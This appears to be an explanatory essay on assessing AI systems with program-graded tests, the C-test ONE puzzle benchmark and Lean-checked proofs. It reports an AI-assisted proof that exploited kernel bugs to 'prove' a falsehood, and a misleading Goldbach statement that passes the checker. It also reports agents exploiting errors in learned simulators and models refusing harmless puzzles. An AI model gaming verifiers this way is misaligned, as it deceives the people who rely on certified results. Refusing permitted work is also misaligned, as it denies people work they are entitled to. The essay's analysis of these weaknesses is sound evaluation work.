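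Grading explanations would be much harder, because no person could write a rubric or check an AI judge's reading of the rules. The evaluator could instead require each explanation to be a program and compare its outputs with the world's on random inputs. One disagreement would prove the explanation wrong. If 10,000 inputs produced no disagreement, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the program and the world differ on less than about 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way. But the explanation might still be wrong about rare cases or about how the world works internally.

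An evaluator could also skip the explanation and test what the agent can do with its knowledge. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test in which an agent explores a world without rewards, then faces a new challenge in a modified version of it. The challenges include predicting later states and noticing that a rule has changed. A program can score them all, so this method would also work in unreadable worlds. The evaluator would learn that the agent had a useful understanding of the world, but would not understand the world any better themselves.

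The limit on experiments also limits how much a system can learn about the rules. AlienCode allows 48 submissions and returns at most 600 characters for each, so a system receives at most 28,800 characters of evidence, or roughly ten pages. If the rules contained more irregular detail than that, no system, however intelligent, could learn them all. A world with a million independent rules would need far more experiments, or tasks that depend on only a small fraction of the rules.

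Extra rules might not make the test harder for strong systems, either. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) describes 27 families of generated worlds with 178 difficulty levels. In trials of harder levels, adding more hidden structure did not hold back the stronger model, but most of the longer, multi-stage investigations did. To challenge strong systems, designers may therefore do better to lengthen the investigation than to add rules.

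Flaws would also be harder to find. Chauhan could recognise the unintended quantity in Conservation because the agents reported it in a short formula. In a world that nobody could read, a similar shortcut might look like brilliant play. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that if AI models help to create test worlds, the results might favour those models. Evaluators can look for some of these flaws by running simple programs in each world. Ji and colleagues ran standard methods that use no language model, and together these solved 14 of the 64 worlds that had no random behaviour.

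Some worlds already have rules that nobody can read, because a neural network generates them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a game, then trained an agent inside the imitation. Such an agent can find strategies that work only because of errors in the imitation. A high score from one of these strategies is a false success if the imitation is supposed to stand for the game, but a real success if the network is the benchmark world, because its errors are then rules of that world.

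## C-test ONE: questions with certified answers that no system can yet solve

A program can grade answers about rules that nobody can read, but grading doesn't show how hard the questions are. Designers usually estimate difficulty from how many people or AI systems succeed. This doesn't work for a question that nobody has solved, which might be very hard, slightly too hard or broken. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes C-test ONE, which tries to avoid this problem by generating sequence puzzles with known answers and estimating the difficulty of each one before any system has solved it.

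### Knowing an answer without finding it

In one of the puzzles, each term is a snooker ball and a number. The balls repeat in order of their point values, from red (1) to black (7). To get the number for term *n*, multiply *n* by the ball's value, square the result, add up its digits, add *n*, reverse the digits, and halve the result if it is even. The fourth ball is brown, which is worth 4 points. So 4 × 4 = 16, 16² = 256, 2 + 5 + 6 = 13, 13 + 4 = 17, and 17 reversed is 71. Since 71 is odd, it is not halved, and the fourth term is "brown 71".

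Anyone who has the rule can work out that the 61st term is "blue 4", but a test-taker sees only the first 60 terms and has to infer the rule from them. Twelve AI models each tried three times to predict the next five terms, and all 36 attempts failed.

Scientists call this an inverse problem because the solver has to infer a cause from its effects. The examiner has the easy task of choosing a rule, running it, showing the beginning of the output and asking for the rest. The examiner can therefore set a question they could never have answered themselves.

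A recorded event can also supply an answer. In the benchmark DiceBench, a model gets a video of a rolling die that ends before the die comes to rest, and must predict which number will land face up. The evaluator knows the answer from the rest of the recording, even if no person could have predicted it. However, nobody knows how much of the outcome the clip determines, whereas an examiner who creates questions from a rule knows that there is a pattern to find. A model that scores only slightly above the one in six expected by chance may therefore have done as well as possible.

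### Levin's Kt

Kolmogorov complexity is an incomplete measure of difficulty because it counts only the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure in 1973 that includes both:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps it takes, and $U$ is the reference machine.

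The sum comes from universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time. A 10-bit program gets about 1/1,024 of the computer's time, so if it needs 1,000 steps to produce the right output, the whole search takes about 1,024 × 1,000 steps, or roughly a million. In general, the search takes about $2^{l(p)} \times \tau(p)$ steps, whose base-2 logarithm is $l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p)$. A Kt of 20 bits therefore means about a million steps, and each additional bit doubles that number. The search time is an upper limit on the effort required, since a solver with a good idea can skip most of the search.

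Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. A program that contains the string and prints it sets an upper limit on the string's Kt. The search can abandon any other program once its running time would take it over that limit, so the search for the minimum always ends.

### Ruling out rival answers

Many rules fit the visible part of any sequence, as they did with 2, 4, 6, 8. The original C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, dealt with this by admitting only "unquestionable" sequences. A sequence is unquestionable if the simplest rule that fits its visible terms, and every fitting rule that is about as simple, continue it in the same way.

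The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because two rules of about equal length fit it. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d. A test-taker who answers d has therefore made no mistake. Showing the sixth letter would rule out one of the rules.

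Legg and Hutter point out that this requirement also makes a test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. If the intended rule is much simpler than its rivals, small changes in the lengths of programs won't alter the right answer. They also note that the C-test is static, so the test-taker never has to choose actions that affect what happens later. C-test ONE shares this limitation.

The original test measured program length in a minimal computer language and found the shortest programs by trying them one after another. According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, people took a test made from these problems. Trying every program was too slow for finding long ones. A minimal language also contains no facts about the world, so a program that lists the kings and queens of England would have to spell out every name.

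### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE uses language models as its reference machines, mainly Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download. A program is now an instruction in ordinary English, such as "the kings and queens of England". Its length is the number of bits it takes to specify the instruction, given what the model expects to read:

$$c(p \mid x) = -\log_2 P(p \mid x)$$

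$P(p \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to instruction $p$ given text $x$. An instruction with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits to encode. Common phrases take fewer bits than arbitrary details.

The difficulty of a puzzle is the size of the smallest hint that gets Qwen3-14B, a fairly weak model, to continue the sequence correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model writes along the way. If the model needs no hint, the difficulty is just the logarithm. Puzzles that Qwen3-14B can't solve without help can still be given a difficulty, because the hint can be the entire rule.

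### One puzzle from start to finish

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, writes the rules. For a puzzle on the theme of Michelin stars, it proposed taking turns between star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The test-taker reads down each column in turn:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stars** | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 1 star | 2 stars |
| **Taste** | sweet | sour | salty | bitter | ? |
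| **Day** | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | |

Gemini then followed the rule again from scratch and got the same 70 terms every time, which made the puzzle valid.

Gemini then reworded the rule in nine ways to look for a shorter version, and wrote 21 rival rules that matched the opening terms before diverging. The pipeline added some crude rivals, such as repeating the visible terms forever. The shortest version of the true rule was 131.5 bits long. A rival disqualifies a puzzle if it is at most 20.6 bits longer than that, which is the length of the shortest "except" clause. Without this limit, someone could always create a disqualifying rival by adding an exception to the true rule. With five terms visible, "repeat these five" was only 138.9 bits long, so the puzzle failed. With 13 visible, the shortest rival was 165.0 bits long, so the puzzle passed.

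To certify the puzzle, Qwen3-14B had to produce the next 20 terms. Without a hint it went back to "sweet" after "bitter", and the hint "basic tastes" made no difference. With "5 basic tastes" it included umami and got all 20 right. This hint contributes 31.6 bits and the answer's 1,184 tokens add 10.2 bits, so the estimated difficulty is 41.8 bits.

Finally, 12 AI models received the 13 terms, and each had three attempts to predict the next five. An attempt counted as correct only if all five terms were right. The models got 14 of 36 attempts right, and the most common mistake was returning to "sweet".

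That answer may not deserve to be marked wrong, since the visible terms contain four tastes and returning to the first is a natural way to continue. Qwen3-14B did the same when given the hint "basic tastes", which took 30.8 bits, slightly fewer than the hint that worked. Gemini had considered a rival rule with four tastes, but it interprets "basic tastes" as five, so the rival had to specify four and needed too many bits to be counted. Whether this puzzle is unquestionable seems to depend on which model interprets the rules.

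Hernández-Orallo suggests treating the reference machine's own unaided continuation as a rival, which would probably have caught this case. This is a better remedy than comparing the complexity of rules for a model that can already see the terms. For such a model, a very simple rule is enough to copy those terms, so "repeat the above" would disqualify every puzzle.

### Does the difficulty scale work?

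About a third of the puzzles survived all the checks with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine:

| Stage | Puzzles left |
|---|---|
| Gemini wrote a rule and a sequence | 151 |
| Valid: Gemini could reproduce the sequence consistently | 107 |
| Unquestionable: no rival came too close | 71 |
| Certified: Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence with some hint | 51 |

The smaller Qwen3-8B certified only 32 puzzles, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning certified 38.

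The 12 models did worse on puzzles with higher estimates. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Success fell at every step:

| Difficulty (bits) | Puzzles | Success, all 12 models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
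| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This is good evidence that the scale predicts difficulty, but much weaker evidence that Kt is the reason. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule, a far cruder measure, has a correlation of −0.68 with success. The hint's contribution to Kt has a correlation of −0.78 on its own, so including running time adds almost nothing. Even a million tokens of running time would add only 20 bits to Kt. Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in tests where agents act over long periods. Kt has a clearer advantage in the harder half of the puzzles, where its correlation with success for the six strongest models is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the character count.

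A model's ability on this scale is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. The two rankings have a correlation of +0.76. This suggests that the puzzles measure something related to general capability, though ten models that differ so widely in strength would probably rank similarly on many tests.

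### The puzzles above 190 bits

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ability of the 12 models. Its fitted success rate drops below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified puzzle is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window" and argues that it leaves room to measure much stronger models.

The range contains only ten puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%, so the experiment can't rule out that it would solve more than a third of such puzzles. Five of the puzzles were never solved by any of the 12 models, while the six strongest models solved two others on 61% and 78% of attempts. Those two combine familiar lists, such as chess pieces and rainbow colours. Qwen3-14B needed a hint that spelled out the lists, which made the puzzles look harder than they were for larger models.

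Only one puzzle lies above 303 bits, so the top of the range depends entirely on it. It takes words in turn from four lists, spells them backwards and numbers them. One list contains Scrooge, Marley, Fred and Cratchit, and another contains "silent", "jingle", "deck" and "joy", the opening words of Christmas songs. Test-takers see 13 terms, which include only the first three words of each of these two lists, so they have to guess "Cratchit" and "joy", although "Tim" would fit the characters from *A Christmas Carol* about as well. One attempt in 36 succeeded. The high estimate reflects arbitrary choices by Gemini at least as much as a deep pattern.

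The snooker puzzle, at 303 bits, is a better example of what the test is meant to provide. Its rule determines every term, and Qwen3-14B could follow the rule when given Gemini's full wording but could not find it on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all gave the same wrong answer at least once: blue 27, pink 37, black 9, red 57, yellow 77. The rule gives these values for terms 54 to 58. The models had evidently found no pattern in the numbers and copied them from the previous time those colours appeared.

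Another puzzle shows how poorly all-or-nothing scores can reflect a model's understanding of the rule. The rule starts with two numbers, 1 and 3. At each step it prints the chemical element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, then doubles that number, subtracting 118 if the result is too large. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the doubling and the subtraction but missed the second number, so it scored zero. Claude Sonnet 5 was right all three times but may not have understood the rule any better. It could have copied the five missing terms from elements already shown, because by the end of the visible terms the sequence prints each block of eight elements twice.

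"Unsolved" also means only that these models failed under these conditions. The strongest models could write at most 16,000 tokens per attempt. Anthropic's models refused many of the puzzles, perhaps because strings of odd symbols resembled attempts to bypass their safety rules. Substitute models then answered, supplying about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, was not among the 12 models tested.

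### How the estimates can go wrong

Each difficulty estimate is an upper bound on the true Kt for Qwen3-14B, because the search tries only some of the possible hints. In a puzzle of month names spelled backwards, the hint "Month names reversed" succeeded and gave an estimate of 39.5 bits. "Months reversed" would have given 38.0 bits, but the pipeline never tried it. Further searching also lowered the estimates for the two puzzles with familiar lists. The range from 190 to 380 bits could therefore shrink or lose some of its puzzles as the search improves.

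A more thorough search would not fix every error, because Kt depends on the reference machine's knowledge. A model with more knowledge may need less help, or none. Hernández-Orallo reduces this problem by comparing three reference machines, which ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. But only Qwen3-14B certified any of the ten hardest puzzles, so the other two can't be used to check the Kt estimates for those puzzles.

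A puzzle can also be much harder than its estimate suggests. Encryption methods are quick to run, and their output is designed to look like noise. A rule that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a short password might take one line to state, yet a solver could infer almost nothing from the visible terms. No such puzzle passed certification, because Qwen3-14B could not run code or carry out the encryption itself. With a reference machine that had access to a computer, such puzzles could pass.

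### When an AI model writes the answer key

In the 256-state world, a program computes the exact answer, but in C-test ONE, Gemini applies the rule itself, and the pipeline accepts its answer if it keeps getting the same one. This catches random mistakes but not consistent ones. One puzzle that Phi-4-reasoning certified contains the same arithmetic mistake in 15 of its terms, and a test-taker who applied the rule correctly would have lost marks. Ordinary software could recompute the answers when the rules involve only arithmetic. Rules that depend on facts, such as the order of US presidents, would need a reliable source.

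After the test, Hernández-Orallo checked the puzzles and found that three of the 51 had a simpler reading than the intended one. One numbered the words of "Mary had a little lamb" and then started again, but the models reasonably continued the nursery rhyme. Another used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but the five visible numbers each had just one digit. Without these three puzzles, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens to −0.84.

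These faults were easier to spot because the models agreed on the same wrong answer. Such agreement doesn't always indicate a fault, though, because the strongest models also agreed on a wrong answer to the snooker puzzle, where they were only copying. When no one can solve a puzzle, a person can still check it for faults by reading the rule, which Gemini writes in a few lines of English or code. If the rules became too long to read, the examiner would have to rely on the automatic search for rivals, which missed all three faults.

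Gemini 3.6 Flash also graded the answers and took the test. To look for favouritism, Hernández-Orallo compared its grading with a mechanical check of the five terms. Gemini had wrongly accepted one of its own 153 answers and between zero and three from each of the other models. It scored 12 bits higher than its Epoch rating predicts, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in making the test, scored 11 bits higher than its own rating predicts. Any advantage therefore appears to be small. Since the answers are short lists, a program could grade most of them, which would avoid the question of favouritism.

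### SuperARC: taking human knowledge out

C-test ONE treats shared human knowledge as part of the reference machine. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tries to remove that knowledge. They argue that tests based on human questions reward models for remembering their training text. In their main test, models must therefore find a formula that reproduces each of a set of short strings of 0s and 1s.

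They divide correct answers into three kinds. The least valuable simply prints the string. An "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the 1s, which is little better than copying. Any other correct formula counts as a real attempt to capture the pattern. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of all answers that are real attempts, ordinal and printed, and each $\delta$ measures how well answers of that kind compress the strings. A perfect score is 1, and a model that only copies can't get more than 0.01.

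GPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models on 100 binary strings, with 0.042. All its answers were correct, but each was a list of positions. Several newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored 0 because all their formulas were wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at this kind of reasoning, and that further progress requires combining language models with symbolic methods such as their own.

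The scores only weakly support that conclusion. A model that can write software can also copy a short string, so a score of 0 probably reflects how the newer models approached the task more than what they could do. A model that looks for a pattern and makes a mistake scores lower than one that never looks. If a string is random, printing it is the best possible answer, yet it earns almost nothing. The table gives a perfect 1.000 to the researchers' own method and to the idealised agent AIXI, but the researchers set that score by design as a reference point.

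Hernández-Orallo criticizes SuperARC for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, not checking for rival continuations, and treating cultural knowledge as contamination. He also finds it unsurprising that language models mostly print the sequence when they have so little to work with. The criticism about rival continuations applies mainly to a separate experiment in which models predicted the next digits. In the main test, a formula only has to reproduce the string the model can already see, so rival continuations don't affect whether it is correct.

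The *SuperARC* paper partly answers the other criticisms. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues state that they can easily generate new sequences, so the set need not stay fixed. They also tried sequences of ordinary whole numbers, and the models did much better. They attribute this to memory, since familiar number sequences appear in training text, so they kept to binary strings.

But the models may also be better at finding patterns in a notation they know well. Newly invented rules in familiar notation help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 59% of its attempts at C-test ONE's 71 unquestionable puzzles, many of which combine several steps in ways it is unlikely to have seen. It also worked out most of the rules of AlienCode, which no training text described. Both results are hard to explain by memory alone.

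Removing human knowledge doesn't make a test neutral, either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate complexity from a table of very small computer programs. For longer strings, they combine these values with a statistical measure whose results can depend on how they divide the string into blocks. C-test ONE has a more obvious bias towards English and Western culture, which Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. Its three reference machines agree closely with one another, but all are language models that learned from human writing. A puzzle that takes 300 bits to explain in English might be obvious to a system with a concept that English has no word for.

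## Machine-checked proofs that outrun human understanding

C-test ONE needs an answer key, which an AI model writes. In mathematics, an evaluator can set a question that nobody has answered, because a program can check a proof without knowing one in advance. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a benchmark, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, that includes 1,642 open problems. A system solves one by submitting a proof that the program accepts. During 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics with machine-checked proofs, some of which run to millions of lines.

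### How Lean checks a proof

The checking program is usually Lean, a proof assistant, which lets people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct.

A user first writes a formal statement of the theorem in Lean's language. The user or an AI system then supplies a proof, often as short commands that make Lean fill in routine steps. Lean expands these into a proof object, which spells out every step. A proof object for "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. One for "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. One for "there is a number with this property" can be a particular number paired with a proof that it has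 the property.

A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that every piece of the proof object fits. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the software building the proof object is untrusted by design. If that software makes a mistake or an AI system tries to insert a false step, the kernel should reject the result.

But the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of it. With Lean's mathematics library loaded, a theorem with the same flaw takes three lines:

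```lean
def SumsTo (p q n : ℕ) : Prop := p + q - n = 0
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (he : Even n) (h : 6 ≤ n) : ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ SumsTo p q n :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by unfold SumsTo; omega⟩
```

The first line defines "p and q sum to n" to mean that subtracting n from p + q leaves 0. The second states that for every even n from 6 upwards, there are primes p and q that sum to n. The third proves this by using 3 for both primes, whatever n is.

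Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The definition in the first line therefore counts 3 and 3 as summing to 20. The proof is correct, but it proves nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who read only the second line would probably miss the problem.

Karazoupis submitted the misleading version to a public checking service, where it passed all six kernel checks. A separate calculation showed that 3 and 3 gave the wrong sum for every one of 999,998 even numbers except 6.

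### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Its official text gives four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem:

| | In unlimited space | In space that repeats |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth | A | B |
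| For some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force, no smooth solution lasts forever | C | D |

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. The difficulty was to make the huge terms in the equations nearly cancel, so that the force stays smooth as the speed blows up. After the AI agents found the proof, checking it in Lean took 17 hours.

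The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* identified the outside force as the central issue. It also took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rated its result against the formal criteria. The official text gives little support for such doubts, because C and D explicitly allow a force. OpenAI also took its success condition from an existing Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as notation. This makes it much less likely that anyone adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

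The September proof left A and B open, so a fluid with no outside force might still have stayed smooth forever. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). This proof also has a version that a computer can check. A force of zero counts as smooth, so an unforced blowup from a permitted starting flow proves C or D as well as refuting A or B. The November result is stronger because a blowup that needs a nonzero force doesn't refute A or B. A successful check looks the same in both cases, so people have to read the statements to see the difference.

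Checking the theorem also doesn't check the written explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the arguments differ in places. For example, to bound the first *m* derivatives of one function, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5.

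Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors instead, so Lean accepted a valid proof of a true theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

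Bastounis and colleagues say that mathematicians who study OpenAI's paper to understand the blowup are reading an argument that the kernel hasn't checked. They don't claim that the paper contains an error of this kind.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

Another Millennium Prize problem concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Solving it requires proving that the theory exists as consistent mathematics in four dimensions and has a mass gap. A mass gap means that the energy of every state other than the vacuum exceeds the vacuum's by at least some fixed positive amount.

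OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory in October 2026, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind the proof.

The mass gap was still open in late November because proving that a quantum theory exists doesn't prove that it has a mass gap. The quantum theory of a free electromagnetic field exists, for example, but has no mass gap, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. Experts must also judge whether the formal definition of a quantum theory matches what physicists mean by one, since a kernel takes definitions as given.

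### When people catch up

Sometimes people understand a proof soon after a computer has checked it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that better methods could reduce the exponent only to some fixed fraction of *n*.

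In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with 3-SAT algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The website that published Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labelled it "Human understanding: some parts". But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

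An algorithm that correctly refutes a hypothesis can still be useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Szeider also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The result matters because researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

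The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture followed a similar course. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies enough, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*.

This matters for quantum computing because a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after reading its input *T* times. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the probability hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this takes relatively few readings on most inputs, so a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage at answering yes-or-no questions about random data.

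PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof found by an unreleased Anthropic model, with a complete version in Lean. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admitted that he didn't yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had worked through and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition.

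A readable proof is not necessarily more trustworthy. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, described it as looking "very approachable and clear", but it turned out to be wrong. The 2026 proof, which was certified before most experts could follow it, was already more trustworthy than Keller and Klein's.

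### Proofs that people may never follow

Some correct proofs may contain little to understand. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether you can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) described their work as the new longest computer proof.

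The proof splits the possible colourings into a huge number of cases, and a program showed that each case leads to a contradiction. The full proof took up about 200 terabytes. A person can understand the question, the method of splitting it up and how a program checks each case. But nobody has an explanation for why the limit falls at 7,825, and there may not be one much shorter than the list of cases.

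The phrase "a proof that no human can check" had appeared in news coverage of an earlier computer proof, whose certificate was about as large as Wikipedia. A commentary from Inria, the French computer science institute, objected to this emphasis on size. The objection seems fair, since a person who can check the checking program doesn't need to read the certificate.

The Riemann hypothesis is a more important example. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its easiest version: the number of primes up to *n* differs by at most roughly √*n* from what you would expect if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. In November 2026, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove this and a more general version in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take 200 days. Aaronson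 expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* discusses a proposal to test AI systems with questions that people can't answer but whose answers they would easily understand. Its example is the AI disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which said that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed. The Riemann proof would fail the requirement that answers be easy to understand, but that requirement is stricter than an evaluator needs. To know that the system succeeded, people have to understand what it proved and have good reason to trust the kernel.

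### Whether to trust the kernel

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks a strict sceptic doesn't know a theorem is true without having studied its proof. He is right, but the same applies to most human mathematics, since few people have studied the proofs of the theorems they use. A more practical question is how often such authorities are wrong.

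In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after another user isolated and reported the bug.

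A second, independently written kernel called nanoda also accepted the proof in a version that was a week out of date. Nanoda had a different bug, and the proof exploited both. According to de Moura, Kumar thought this was probably a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Independent kernels protect well against accidental errors, which would rarely affect both in the same place, but less well against an AI system that can search each kernel for weaknesses.

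de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the response. Lean now includes four extra kernels, and one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof, so there is some circularity. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also undermine it. The developers therefore produced a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

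Size remains a problem. De Moura says that the current way of using the extra kernels doesn't scale to the largest proofs, and one project already exceeds 50 million lines. Even an ordinary check can require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People without access to such a machine may be unable to confirm the result for themselves.

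Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's flaws to prove something false, but he sees no sign that this has happened with the Riemann hypothesis. He notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. This record is encouraging but short. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and it retracted three of those without Lean code because of a sign error. At the same rate, only two or three of the papers with Lean code would have been retracted, so having none could be luck. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence.

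### How often the statement is wrong

Errors in formal statements are much more common than known kernel bugs. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state it in Lean using natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false and has no correct proof. An error in a statement can also make a problem trivial, as in the Goldbach example.

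Benchmarks contain many faulty formal statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of those in miniF2F, a widely used set of school-level and competition problems. It also found that most of the formal problems had been simplified, which made them easier than intended.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, such as a possible division by zero, which Lean defines as 0. Many were harmless, and some problems appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate. In 398 cases, the program proved that something was wrong. Half of these came from one benchmark that declared statements as axioms, which lets a system "prove" a statement by citing it.

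The number of proven faults is only a minimum, because a program can't check whether a sensible-looking statement is the one its author intended. AI models can help find these mismatches but raise many false alarms. In a set of labelled problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

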